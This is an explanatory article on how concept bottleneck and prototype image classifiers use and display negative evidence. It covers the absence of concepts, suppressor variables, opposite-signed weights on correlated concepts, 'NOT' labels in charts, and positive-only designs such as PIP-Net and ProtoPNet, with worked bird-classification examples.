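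Yellow was present in this image and has a negative number for the bunting, which could have two causes. Yellow may have lowered the bunting's class score, or it may have raised the goldfinch's score, leaving less probability for the bunting. The second is plausible because goldfinches are yellow, but telling the two apart would require both class scores. This is also only one image, and masking a yellow region removes its shape and texture as well as its colour.

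### Signs with and without a sigmoid

In a concept bottleneck model, the sign of a concept's contribution can depend on how the first stage passes concept scores to the second. Some designs pass each score through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Others pass on the raw score, which is usually negative for a concept that the model considers absent.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four models on CUB with the 112 majority-vote attributes, two with a sigmoid and two without. The models had similar accuracy, between 75.4% and 78.8%. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each prediction among the concepts.

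In the models with a sigmoid, only concepts the model predicted as present received relevance, and it was always positive. For a Baltimore oriole, one of these models listed yellow underparts and striped wings first. In the models without a sigmoid, present concepts often received negative relevance and absent ones positive relevance. The oriole's yellow underparts had a relevance of −0.19 there, while the absence of a yellow back had +0.19. Furby and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to prioritize the absence of concepts, but they leave the cause open.

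The result for the models with a sigmoid follows partly from the arithmetic. An absent concept has a value close to 0, so its contribution, which is its weight times its value, is also close to 0. The missing rosy breast therefore could not appear on a woodpecker's list in such a model. Its absence would still favor the woodpecker over the finch, because the finch's score would lack the points that a rosy breast would have added, but only a contrast between the two classes would show this.

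The reversed signs in the other models may be an artefact of how the method scales its numbers. In the published tables for the oriole, the relevance values add up to about 1, which suggests that they are shares of a total rather than the contributions themselves. Dividing by a negative total reverses every sign. For example, if present concepts contribute +4 and absent ones −6, the total is −2, and the shares are −2 and +3. These shares are close to the sums in the table for one of the models without a sigmoid.

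The oriole could still win with a negative total, because softmax depends only on differences between class scores. This explanation would also fit an exception that Furby and colleagues report, in which one of these models gave positive relevance to a misclassified bird's present concepts and negative or no relevance to its absent ones. The total may have been positive for that image. The reversed signs are therefore weak evidence that a model relies on absences. Comparing the oriole with its closest rival would be a better test, because neither a negative total nor a shift in the weights could reverse the result.

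### Concepts that correct other concepts

Even when the penalty has fixed the weights and the contrast is clear, a negative weight does not necessarily mean the concept is rarer in the class. Some concepts are useful only because they correct errors in another concept's score. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification.

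*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case that can be adapted to birds. Suppose warm evening light makes every head look redder. The red-head score is then +1 for a woodpecker or −1 for another bird, plus the warmth of the light. A second concept, "warm light", measures only the light, which is equally warm on average for woodpeckers and other birds. The best weights for the woodpecker class are 1 for the red head and −1 for warm light.

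| Photograph | Red-head score | Warm-light score | Woodpecker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker, warm light | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Other bird, warm light | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Woodpecker, cool light | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Other bird, cool light | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

On the red-head score alone, a woodpecker in cool light (0.2) is hard to tell from another bird in warm light (−0.2). Subtracting the light score separates them perfectly. Warm light on its own carries no information about the species, but the explanation for the first photograph lists it with −0.8, as if it were evidence against a woodpecker, and the explanation for the third lists its absence with +0.8.

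The −0.8 is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that woodpeckers avoid evening light, or that the model would give the bird a higher score in cooler light. Cooler light would also lower the red-head score, and the two changes would cancel out.

A suppressor can get a large weight even when its correction is imperfect. Wilming and colleagues also analyse a case in which the two features share only part of their noise. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) illustrates this case with a correlation of 0.8 and both variances set to 1. The best weight on the uninformative feature is then −0.8 times the weight on the informative one. The uninformative feature alone predicts the class no better than chance, but adding it to the informative feature raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. The paper compares several ways of removing correlations from the data before training,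 and only partial regression eliminates the suppressor's influence in this case.

Haufe and colleagues argue that simple linear models also have this problem, even when they are sparse. A good suppressor improves accuracy, so the sparsity penalty tends not to remove it. They consider this a serious obstacle to using explanations to check a model or learn about the world. For example, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model might mean that the model discriminates, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature.

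One remedy is to report each concept's covariance with the model's output as well as its weight. Wilming and colleagues describe this use of covariance, called the pattern approach. In the lighting example, the covariance is 1 for the red head and 0 for warm light, so the suppressor no longer appears as evidence. But the pattern describes a whole set of images and does not show how the model arrived at the score for one photograph, so a reader would need both the covariance and the weight.

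*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) proposes using causal knowledge instead. In its example, a doctor is testing a patient for diabetes, but the patient ate breakfast before the blood test. Average blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 129 is therefore average both for a healthy person who has eaten 110 units and for a person with diabetes who has eaten 10. Once the doctor knows the glucose level, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative relevance, even though this doesn't mean that eating them prevents diabetes.

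Martin and Haufe's modified Shapley values give carbohydrates no relevance, because the calculation accounts for the effects of both breakfast and diabetes on glucose. They stress that other negative values are genuine, and that these cannot be distinguished from spurious ones using the data alone. For a bird classifier, someone would have to supply a causal diagram of up to 211 concepts.

### Correlated concepts can take opposite signs

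A concept can also get a negative weight when it is more common in the class than elsewhere. This happens when a similar concept predicts the class better. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), a physics paper, gives the formula for two features. If R₁ and R₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r is their correlation with each other, the least-squares weights are

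w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) ÷ (1 − r²)

Least squares is not the method that trains a softmax classifier, but it shows the effect clearly. Suppose "a red head" has a correlation of 0.6 with being a woodpecker, "a red crown" has a correlation of 0.5, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The weights are

red head: (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 0.19 = +0.79

red crown: (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6) ÷ 0.19 = −0.21

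A bird that scores +2 on both concepts gets +1.58 for its red head and −0.42 for its red crown. The crown counts against the woodpecker class even though red crowns are more common among woodpeckers than among other birds in this example. The negative weight means only that, among birds whose heads look equally red, those with redder crowns are slightly less likely to be woodpeckers. A suppressor is a concept for which R₂ is zero.

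When two concepts are almost identical, a tiny difference in their correlations with the class can determine which one gets the negative sign. For example, if the concepts have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the class, their weights are +0.80 and −0.20. If a new sample of photographs swapped the 0.60 and the 0.59, the signs would swap too.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied this problem in physics data, including a set of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features. Similar features received large weights of opposite sign, and the weights changed considerably from one training sample to another. This can happen even when a model predicts new data well, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee that the signs are meaningful.

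A squared penalty makes the weights more stable, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can still depend on the penalty's strength. In the red-crown example, a squared penalty of strength 0.1 changes the weights to +0.53 for the head and +0.03 for the crown, so the crown now counts slightly for the woodpecker instead of against it. The predictions hardly change, and their correlation with the correct answers only falls from 0.61 to 0.60. An absolute-value penalty of strength 0.03 sets the crown's weight to zero, which removes the crown from the list.

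Examining concepts one at a time avoids these reversals but may not separate concepts that usually occur together. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties occur almost exclusively on men. The concept activation vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and altering generated faces along the necktie direction also produced features such as moustaches. Scoring each concept separately would credit both, even if the classifier had used only one.

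## How is negative evidence displayed, and how often does it appear?

Published concept explanations mostly use three displays. Bar charts and ranked text lists explain the prediction for one image, and flow diagrams show the weights for a whole class. The displays differ in how much negative evidence they show, and NOT means something different in flow diagrams than in the other two.

### Bar charts, ranked lists and flow diagrams

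The bar charts of Oikarinen and colleagues have a bar for each of the concepts that contribute most by absolute value. Concepts with bars to the right of zero raise the class score, and those with bars to the left lower it. One more bar combines all the remaining concepts, and a heading gives the probability, score and intercept of the class.

The combined bar shows the net sum of the remaining contributions, so it can hide strong evidence for and against the class. A sum of +1 could come from many small positive contributions, or from +6 and −5.

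Srivastava and colleagues present the same information as text, listing five concepts with their contributions in brackets and a final line for the sum of the rest. The concepts shown depend on how the list's designer ranks them. For one photograph of a bird, they published two lists from LM4CV, a 2023 concept model. Both begin with the same four positive contributions, but the fifth item is "distinctive white throat" (−76.91) on one list, with a remainder of −34.89, and a white rump patch (+59.69) on the other, with a remainder of −171.50.

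The two totals are 263.84 and 263.83, so the lists describe the same prediction. The first ranks concepts by absolute value, and the second from the most positive down. The second list shows the evidence against the class only as a negative remainder.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a flow diagram with no photograph. Bands connect concepts on one side to one or two classes on the other, and the width of each band shows the size of the concept weight. The diagram leaves out weights between −0.05 and 0.05. The largest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1.

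### Two meanings of NOT

In the flow diagrams of Oikarinen and colleagues, NOT marks a concept with a negative weight, which the model has learned for a class. In their bar charts, it marks a concept with a negative normalised score, which the model has measured in one image.

In the woodpecker example, the red head has a positive weight, and the spotted wings and rosy breast have negative ones.

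| Concept in the photograph | Label in the class diagram | Label and bar in the image chart |
|---|---|---|
| Red head, visible | red head | red head, +1.8 |
| Spotted wings, visible | NOT spotted wings | spotted wings, −0.2 |
| Red head, hidden | red head | NOT red head, −0.9 |
| Rosy breast, missing | NOT rosy breast | NOT rosy breast, +0.9 |

The model treats a red head as evidence for a woodpecker. On the chart for the bird behind the branch, "NOT red head" has a bar of −0.9 because the model did not detect this evidence. A reader who had learned the convention from the class diagram would wrongly conclude that the model treats a red head as evidence against a woodpecker.

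The bird's wings in the photograph are slightly more spotted than average, and the model lowers the woodpecker's score for that reason. A reader who takes "NOT spotted wings" in the class diagram as a description of the photograph would make the opposite mistake and think the wings are plain.

The two labels match whenever the contribution is positive, because a product is positive only when the weight and the score have the same sign. Most published charts show mainly positive contributions, so a reader can misread the label for a long time without seeing a case that exposes the mistake.

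A bar chart can show all four combinations of signs if it includes both the NOT label and the direction of the bar. The class diagram has no scores, so it looks the same whether the red head is visible or hidden. A text list can show as much as a bar chart if it includes negative contributions. For a study with crowdworkers, Oikarinen and colleagues listed just five concept names, without numbers, and kept only concepts with both a positive score and a positive weight. Of the four examples in the table, only the visible red head could appear on such a list.

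Concept models for text use a similar label with a more specific meaning. Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, built models that rate reviews of restaurants and films. In their charts, "Neg" before a concept marks a negative activation. In a restaurant review, the concept "Service" can be positive, negative or unknown, so "Neg Service" means bad service, not that the review never mentions service. In one example, a negative score for service helped lower the predicted rating from 5 to 4.

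The label "NOT rosy breast" could describe a bird with a white breast or one whose breast is out of view. Tan and colleagues treat these two cases differently when a person corrects a concept by hand. They set the concept's activation to the 5th percentile of its training values for "negative" and to the 50th percentile for "unknown".

### A published list with four NOT items

In their comparison of concept models, Srivastava and colleagues show the Label-free model's explanation of its prediction for a photograph of a brightly coloured bird. They then reduced the model to an average of five non-zero weights per class and produced a new explanation for the same photograph.

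| Item | Original model | Five weights per class |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a brown and white color scheme | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| NOT white and black coloration | 1.66 | not listed |
| iridescent feathers | 1.37 | 0.27 |
| NOT a black bib with white stripes | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| NOT a black and white color scheme | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| NOT yellowish-brown wings | not listed | 0.25 |
| Sum of other concepts | 4.22 | 0.00 |
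| Total | 11.32 | 4.60 |

The bird is probably a male painted bunting, which has a blue head, a green back and red underparts. Two other models' lists for the same photograph include a blue head, an olive back and "a lot of blue and green".

Four of the five concepts on the original list are NOT items, and together they contribute 5.73, or 51% of the total. In the reduced model, the NOT items contribute 4.33 of 4.60, or 94%. All of these contributions are positive, which means the missing colours support the model's prediction. A reader who takes NOT to mean "evidence against" would misread almost the whole list.

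"White and black coloration" and "a black and white color scheme" are two names for the same property. Their contributions add up to 2.67, so a model that combined them would have put black and white colouring at the top of the list.

The list also describes the bird poorly. None of its items refers to blue, green or red, and someone who saw only the list could not tell a painted bunting from other birds that lack black, brown or white markings. The missing colours may be among the concepts in the remainder of 4.22, but the reduced model has no remainder and its explanation still doesn't include them.

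Reducing the number of weights does not always make NOT items more prominent. For another bird in the comparison, which was mostly yellow, the original list had one NOT item, "a red crest on the head", which contributed 0.99 out of 11.03. The reduced list had no NOT items, and "a yellow head" supplied 2.36 of a total of about 3.2.

### How often NOT items appear

Srivastava and colleagues also counted NOT items across the CUB bird photographs. They took the five largest contributions for each of the 5,790 photographs, which gave 28,950 items.

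| Model | NOT items | Share of all items | Average per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 6,687 | 23.10% | 1.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 162 | 0.56% | 0.03 |

A typical list from the Label-free model therefore has about one NOT item. The painted bunting's list, with four, is unusual. Srivastava and colleagues show three original lists from this model in their main comparison, and 8 of the 15 items (53%) are NOT items. This is more than twice the rate in the full count, so the examples make the model look more dependent on absences than it usually is.

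The count also weights every item equally, whatever its contribution. One of the 162 NOT items from VLG-CBM appears in the explanation of a bobolink, a songbird. A black V on the back contributed 4.30, a black and white striped head contributed 1.94, and the absence of white stripes above the eyes contributed 0.01. The absence made up less than 0.2% of the total contribution of 6.62, but it counts as one item in five. A share of total contribution would be a more useful statistic than a share of items.

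The gap between the two models is still very large, and differences in how they learn concepts probably explain much of it. The Label-free model learns to match CLIP similarities, which vary continuously from image to image. VLG-CBM learns from an object detector's yes-or-no labels, and most concepts are usually labeled "no".

This matters because the model normalises the scores. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of the training images, and its score is exactly 1 when present and 0 when absent. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the normalised scores are

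present: (1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.0995 = +9.95

absent: (0 − 0.01) ÷ 0.0995 = −0.10

With the same weight, this concept's presence contributes 99 times as much as its absence. For a concept present in half of the images, the normalised scores are +1 and −1, so absence counts as much as presence. VLG-CBM uses continuous scores rather than exact zeros and ones, so its imbalance is less extreme, but rare concepts should still produce large positive scores and small negative ones.

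The detector also searches each training photograph only for concepts that a language model has listed for that photograph's species. If the list for a species doesn't mention a rosy breast, all its photographs count as lacking one, even if the birds have one. A concept marked as present then narrows the possibilities to a small group of species, so the classifier relies less on absent concepts to tell species apart.

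### Are NOT items informative?

Srivastava and colleagues call the Label-free model's frequent use of negative concepts "less informative", and a simple count supports them. If 10 of 200 species have a red head, knowing that a bird has a red head narrows the candidates to 10, while knowing that it lacks one still leaves 190. Most concepts on a long list apply to few species, so the absence of a concept usually rules out few species.

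The class diagrams of Oikarinen and colleagues show several absences of this kind. For the class "automobile" in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the negative weights include "a rider", "a tail", "a bow and stern" and "large antlers (on males)". These weights are sensible for this dataset because the other classes include horses, ships and deer. But "NOT large antlers" is useless as a description of a car, and it would baffle a reader who doesn't know the other classes.

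An even stranger example comes from LaBo, another concept model from 2023. For the mostly yellow bird, a version with five weights per class gave its largest contribution, 1.10, to NOT "sometimes called the 'sea sparrow' due to its black and white plumage". This contribution may reflect the missing black and white plumage, but the phrase also includes a nickname, which a photograph cannot show, and the reader has to guess which part counted.

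The absence of a feature is much more useful once only a few candidates are left. The missing rosy breast accounted for most of the woodpecker's lead over the house finch, so removing NOT items from that explanation would leave out most of the reason for the decision.

A NOT item is therefore informative when it names something that a plausible rival would have. The painted bunting's list does badly by this test because its absences are poorly chosen. The lack of a brown and white colour scheme rules out many sparrows, but few people would mistake a blue, green and red bird for a sparrow. If the list showed the rival species next to each NOT item, readers could judge each item individually.

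### Why so few contributions are negative

A NOT item has a score below average, while a negative contribution lowers the class score. The Label-free model's lists contain many NOT items but hardly any negative contributions. In the three examples from Srivastava and colleagues, all 15 listed contributions are positive, even in the version that ranks concepts by absolute value.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that sparsity is the reason. The Label-free model and VLG-CBM have a sparse final layer, which keeps only the concepts relevant to a class, and the researchers expect relevant concepts to contribute positively. LM4CV has a dense final layer that connects every concept to every class, so irrelevant concepts can contribute negatively.

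To give LM4CV five weights per class, Srivastava and colleagues had to limit the whole model to five concepts, which all 200 species share. Two of these concepts lowered the score for the painted bunting. A broad tail "shorter than other pelican species" contributed −36.48, and mottled brown on the upper body contributed −243.90. The other three concepts added 529.58, for a total of 249.20.

LM4CV differs from the other two models in more than its final layer, so comparing it with them can't isolate that layer's effect. Oikarinen and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they trained their own model without the sparsity constraint. The ten individual bars on that model's poodle chart include contributions of −0.47 and −0.36, which fits the hypothesis, although this is only one image.

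Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. A sparse layer would keep a relevant concept such as the woodpecker's red head, but that concept still contributes negatively when a branch hides the head.

The choice of class also strongly affects how much negative evidence a chart shows. Nearly all published charts explain the model's predicted class, the one with the highest score. A class with large negative contributions rarely gets the highest score, so its chart rarely appears. In the woodpecker photograph, the only negative contribution to the predicted class is a small one from the spotted wings, but a chart for the house finch would show strong negative evidence from the missing rosy breast.

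An artificial example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose a model has 200 classes, and each non-zero weight produces a contribution of either +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. Half of all contributions in the model are then negative. The highest-scoring class looks very different:

| Non-zero weights per class | Typical positive contributions in the winning class | Typical negative contributions in the winning class |
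|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 211 | about 125 | about 86 |

With five weights, the probability that a given class has only positive contributions is 1 in 32. The probability that at least one of 200 classes does is

1 − (31 ÷ 32)²⁰⁰ = 99.8%

so the chart for the winner almost never contains a negative bar. With more weights, such a clean sweep becomes very unlikely, and the winner has some evidence against it. Sparse models would therefore have fewer negative contributions in their charts even if sparsity did nothing to select relevant concepts. Real contributions vary in size and are not independent, so the figures in the table are only illustrations.

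Charts for losing classes would help to separate the two explanations. Negative contributions would be rare in these charts if the sparsity penalty were the main cause, since it applies to every class, but common if the selection effect were. The charts would also show someone who expected a different answer what counted against it.

### Older and newer displays

Medical decision aids displayed evidence for and against a conclusion long before concept models existed. An evidence balance sheet lists findings that support a diagnosis in one column and findings that oppose it in another, and adds up their weights. The column shows the direction of the evidence, so the wording can just describe the patient, and "no fever" can appear in either column without confusion.

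A nomogram is a chart with a scale for each finding, on which a user reads off points and adds them up. For a naive Bayes classifier, which treats findings as independent within each class, the points come from the logarithm of a ratio:

points for a finding = ln (its frequency in the class ÷ its frequency outside the class)

A concept's presence and absence each get their own points. Suppose 2% of woodpeckers and 30% of other birds have a rosy breast. A rosy breast gets ln(0.02 ÷ 0.30) = −2.71, and its absence gets ln(0.98 ÷ 0.70) = +0.34. The scale shows both values side by side, so the user sees that a rosy breast would be strong evidence against a woodpecker, while its absence is only weak evidence in favour. A bar chart for one photograph shows only the value that applies to that photograph.

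Force plots, a common display for the Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee described, start from the average prediction. Arrows in one colour push the prediction up, arrows in another push it down, and they meet at the final score. Each arrow's label gives the feature's name and value. For the woodpecker, the plot would start at 0.1, and an arrow labelled "rosy breast = −1.5" would push the prediction up by 0.9. The reader can see the sign of the score and the sign of the contribution separately, without a NOT label. However, the score means little to a reader who doesn't know how the designers normalised it.

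Some newer displays leave out negative evidence. METU ImageLab, a research group at Middle East Technical University, runs an online study that shows people explanations from two concept bottleneck models side by side. Each explanation lists five concepts, each with a positive number. In one example, both models mistook a fish crow for a groove-billed ani, another black bird. The first model's numbers are 0.291, 0.255, 0.180, 0.150 and 0.125, which add up to 1.001, and the second model's add up to 1.000.

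These sums suggest that the numbers are shares of the five listed concepts' total, not the original contributions. If so, readers cannot tell from the display how much of the class score came from these concepts. The display has no line for the rest of the score and no NOT items.

The study's instructions would also make NOT items hard to rate. METU ImageLab's *What is this study about?* asks participants whether the concepts are "actually visible in the image" and meaningful for the predicted class. A correct NOT item names a concept that is absent from the image, so it fails the first condition.

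Most of the listed concepts fit the correct answer as well as the wrong one, apart from "a large, black spider", the first model's top concept. Fish crows have black feathers, and "large black bird" describes them well. The lists show why the models predicted a black bird, but little about why they predicted an ani rather than a crow. The deciding concept may have been a feature of fish crows that the models did not detect, which this display cannot show.

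## Can a classifier be designed to use only present concepts, or to state absences openly?

A display can leave out absences that the model used. A designer can also change the model so that absent concepts contribute nothing to a class's score, or so that the explanation names every absence the model relies on. The first change keeps absences out of the list for any one class, but they can still decide which of two classes wins.

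In a linear final layer, the possible kinds of evidence depend on whether concept scores can be negative and whether weights can be negative.

| Concept scores | Weights | Absent concepts | Present concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Positive or negative | Can raise or lower the class score | Can raise or lower the class score |
| Positive or negative | Never negative | Can only lower it | Can only raise it |
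| Never negative | Positive or negative | Contribute nothing | Can raise or lower it |
| Never negative | Never negative | Contribute nothing | Can only raise it |

The Label-free model belongs in the first row. Banning negative weights would move it to the second row, where a woodpecker's red head still contributes −0.9 when it is hidden.

### Models that only add evidence

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) allows no negative scores or weights. Its concepts are prototypes, recurring visual patterns that the model shows as patches of training photographs instead of naming them. At each location in an image, the network divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes. A prototype's score is its highest value at any location, so it runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A class's score is the sum of the prototype scores, each multiplied by its weight for that class.

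Nauta and colleagues compare the result to a scoring sheet. For one pet photograph, the explanation of the predicted breed has three patches, each marked where the model found it. *Beyond L₂*, a 2026 paper on explaining prototype models, points out that the prototypes with non-zero weights give the exact class score, so a list of them needs no line for "other concepts".

The designers avoided the usual normalisation because it would turn an absent prototype's zero into some other number. Keeping the zero also lets the model abstain, because every class score is close to zero when an image contains no relevant prototype. With thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a model trained on pets accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

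PIP-Net classified 84.3% of CUB photographs correctly. The average explanation used 4 prototypes for the predicted species and 10 across all species. On PartImageNet, a collection with 158 classes of objects and animals, PIP-Net reached 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary network of the same type. That gap reflects the whole design, including its small set of prototypes, and not only the ban on negative evidence.

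Other models restrict only the scores. In the model of Schrodi and colleagues, a learned threshold gates each concept. This threshold cannot be negative, so a below-average concept never contributes and NOT items cannot occur. The weights can still be negative, so a visible concept can count against a class.

The gate shortens explanations. On ImageNet, an average of 21 of the 3,000 concepts affected the prediction for an image, while the Label-free model used 4,238 of its 4,521. Accuracy was 79.0% with the gate, 79.6% without it and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, the gate made almost no difference to accuracy (74.6% either way), and on a scene dataset it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The versions without the gate also lacked a training step that randomly switches concepts off, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the gate's effect.

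BotCL also combines non-negative activations with weights that can be negative. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues give each concept an activation between 0 and 1 and add a training penalty that pushes it towards 0 or 1. They take a negative weight to mean that the concept rarely occurs with the class. BotCL reached 74.0% accuracy on CUB, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network, but it fell behind on datasets with more than 200 classes.

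### How a positive-only model still uses absences

A model with no negative weights can express "not a woodpecker" by raising the score of another species. Take the woodpecker and the house finch again, with two concepts, a red head and a rosy breast, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. The original weights for these concepts are 0.9 and −0.6 for the woodpecker, and 0.7 and 0.8 for the finch.

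Subtracting the same number from a concept's weight in every class leaves the predictions unchanged. A designer can therefore remove all negative weights by subtracting each concept's lowest weight, which is 0.7 for the red head and −0.6 for the rosy breast. The woodpecker's weights become 0.2 and 0, and the finch's become 0 and 1.4.

| Photograph | Woodpecker, original | Finch, original | Woodpecker, positive-only | Finch, positive-only | Woodpecker's lead |
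|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red head, no rosy breast | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Red head, rosy breast | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.2 |

Both versions predict a woodpecker for the first bird and a finch for the second. But in the positive-only version, the woodpecker's list contains only a red head (+0.2) for both photographs. The rosy breast determines the prediction, but it appears only on the finch's list for the second bird. For the first bird, neither list includes its absence.

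The same subtraction works for any linear final layer, however many classes it has, so banning negative weights does not limit which predictions the layer can make. But it can make the layer less sparse. Suppose 199 of 200 species have a visible eye ring. If negative weights are allowed, the layer needs only a single weight of −1 for the species without one; otherwise, it needs a weight of +1 for each of the other 199. For a marking that only a few species have, positive weights are the sparser choice.

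A class defined by an absence is harder still. Nauta and colleagues use a toy dataset of drawings in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad if there is neither. They use it to argue that sun and dog should be separate prototypes, but it also tests classifiers that use only positive evidence. The sad class must score highest when the sun and the dog both score zero. One solution is to give something in every picture, such as the children, a weight of 0.5 for the sad class. If the sun and the dog each have a weight of 1 for the happy class, the sad class wins 0.5 to 0 when neither is there and loses when either appears. The explanation for a sad picture would then point to the children, although the reason for the prediction is that the sun and the dog are missing.

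### Negative reasoning in ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model, begins training with negative weights and then shrinks them. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), each bird species has ten prototypes, or 2,000 in total for CUB. Each prototype is the network's internal representation of a patch from a training photograph of that species. The explanation for a red-bellied woodpecker matched the bird's head to a typical head of the species with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing to a typical wing with a similarity of 4.392.

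In the first stage of training, every prototype has a fixed weight of +1 for its own species and −0.5 for each other species. The last stage adjusts these weights and adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights for other species, which pushes them towards zero. The designers wanted the model to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a finch because it is not a woodpecker".

The starting weights contain less negative reasoning than they seem to. Let S be an image's total similarity to the ten prototypes of one species, and T its total similarity to all 2,000. The score of that species is

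S − 0.5 × (T − S) = 1.5 × S − 0.5 × T

The last term is the same for every species, so it cancels in the softmax. Weights of +1 and −0.5 therefore give the same probabilities as weights of +1.5 and 0.

In one published example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to one of Brewer's sparrow. From these two prototypes alone, the starting weights give scores of 3.23 for clay-coloured sparrow and −0.53 for Brewer's sparrow. The positive-only weights give 5.93 and 2.17, so clay-coloured sparrow leads by 3.76 with either set of weights.

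Only differences among the negative weights can affect predictions. If a Brewer's sparrow prototype had a weight of −2 for the clay-coloured sparrow and −0.5 for all other species, it would help separate the two species. The penalty discourages such exceptions, but Chen and colleagues report that the last stage improves accuracy overall.

On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet was more accurate than ordinary networks with two of the six underlying networks, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate with the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Small negative weights can also remain despite the penalty. According to *Beyond L₂* (2026), every prototype in a traditional ProtoPNet slightly influences every class. A chart of ten prototypes for the predicted species therefore omits 1,990 other terms, each probably tiny.

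### Present concepts that stand for absences

Earlier layers compute the concept scores that the final layer receives, and those layers can contain negative weights. A score that never falls below zero can therefore still measure an absence.

For example, removing one BotCL pattern made a redrawn 7 look like a 9. Wang and colleagues interpret this pattern as the absence of the stroke that would close the circle. The model counts the pattern as present, and the final layer doesn't mark it as an absence.

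PIP-Net has a subtler version of the problem. *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2025 paper on chest X-rays, describes its prototypes as competing for attention at each location. Suppose the model divides its score for one patch of a bird's breast into 0.7 for "white breast" and 0.3 for "rosy breast". If the breast were pinker, the split might be 0.2 and 0.8. The score for "white breast" would then fall, unless another location matched it better, and any species with a positive weight for a white breast would lose points. Adding a rosy colour can therefore lower a class score even though the final layer has no negative weights.

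### Negative prototypes and prototype trees

Some designers want the model to reason from absences. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists Singh and Yow's 2021 *These Do Not Look Like Those*, whose title reverses ProtoPNet's slogan, among the architectures that use absences to make predictions. An explanation from a model with negative prototypes can include a line such as "the breast does not look like this finch's breast". Equal negative weights across species cancel out, so such a line helps explain the prediction only if the model weights the finch's prototype differently for different species.

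A prototype tree states absences even more directly. At each branch, the model checks whether one prototype is in the image and goes left or right accordingly. The explanation is the path through the tree. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) describes a version that marks absent prototypes in red.

Nauta and colleagues' comparison includes a prototype tree called ProtoTree, which classified 82.2% of CUB photographs correctly with about eight prototypes per explanation. PIP-Net reached 82.0% with a ResNet, a common type of image network, and used 12 prototypes per explanation, or 5 counting only those for the predicted species. Neither design is clearly more accurate on this dataset.

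ProtoTree's prototypes were much less clear than PIP-Net's. Nauta and colleagues checked how often the ten patches that best matched a prototype showed the same body part. The average was 14% for ProtoTree and 65% for PIP-Net with a ResNet. Readers learn very little from a red mark meaning "absent" if the prototype matches a wing in one photograph and a foot in another.

### Rules with negated concepts

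A single logical rule can state both which concepts are present and which are absent. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes a family of neural networks that predict a class and explain the prediction with a rule over named concepts. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) build one that weights the concepts relative to one another, with a training penalty that favours using only a few per class.

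To explain an image, the method takes the concepts left after this competition and rounds each one's score to true or false, usually with a threshold of 0.5. It then joins the true concepts and the negations of the false ones with "and". The rule for a woodpecker image might be "red head and not rosy breast". Joining the rules for many images with "or" gives a rule for the class. In four case studies, Barbiero and colleagues found that these networks were more accurate than other interpretable models and as accurate as black-box ones.

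A negated concept in such a rule may have played no part in the decision. In one of the paper's examples, the class rule "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" simplifies to "nose". The individual rule for an image with a nose and no person is still "not person and nose", although the presence of a person makes no difference. A list of signed contributions would show this as a zero, but with a rule the reader has to compare several images or look at the simplified class rule. Rounding also hides how close a decision was, because a score of 0.49 becomes "not red head" and 0.51 becomes "red head".

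The Deep Concept Reasoner builds a new rule for each image and uses it to make the prediction. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, give the example rule that a banana is "not round and yellow", which omits softness as irrelevant. One small network determines whether each concept is relevant, and another determines whether it should appear as itself or negated. The model then evaluates the rule using truth values between 0 and 1. A negated concept's value is 1 minus the original, and the rule's value is the lowest among its parts.

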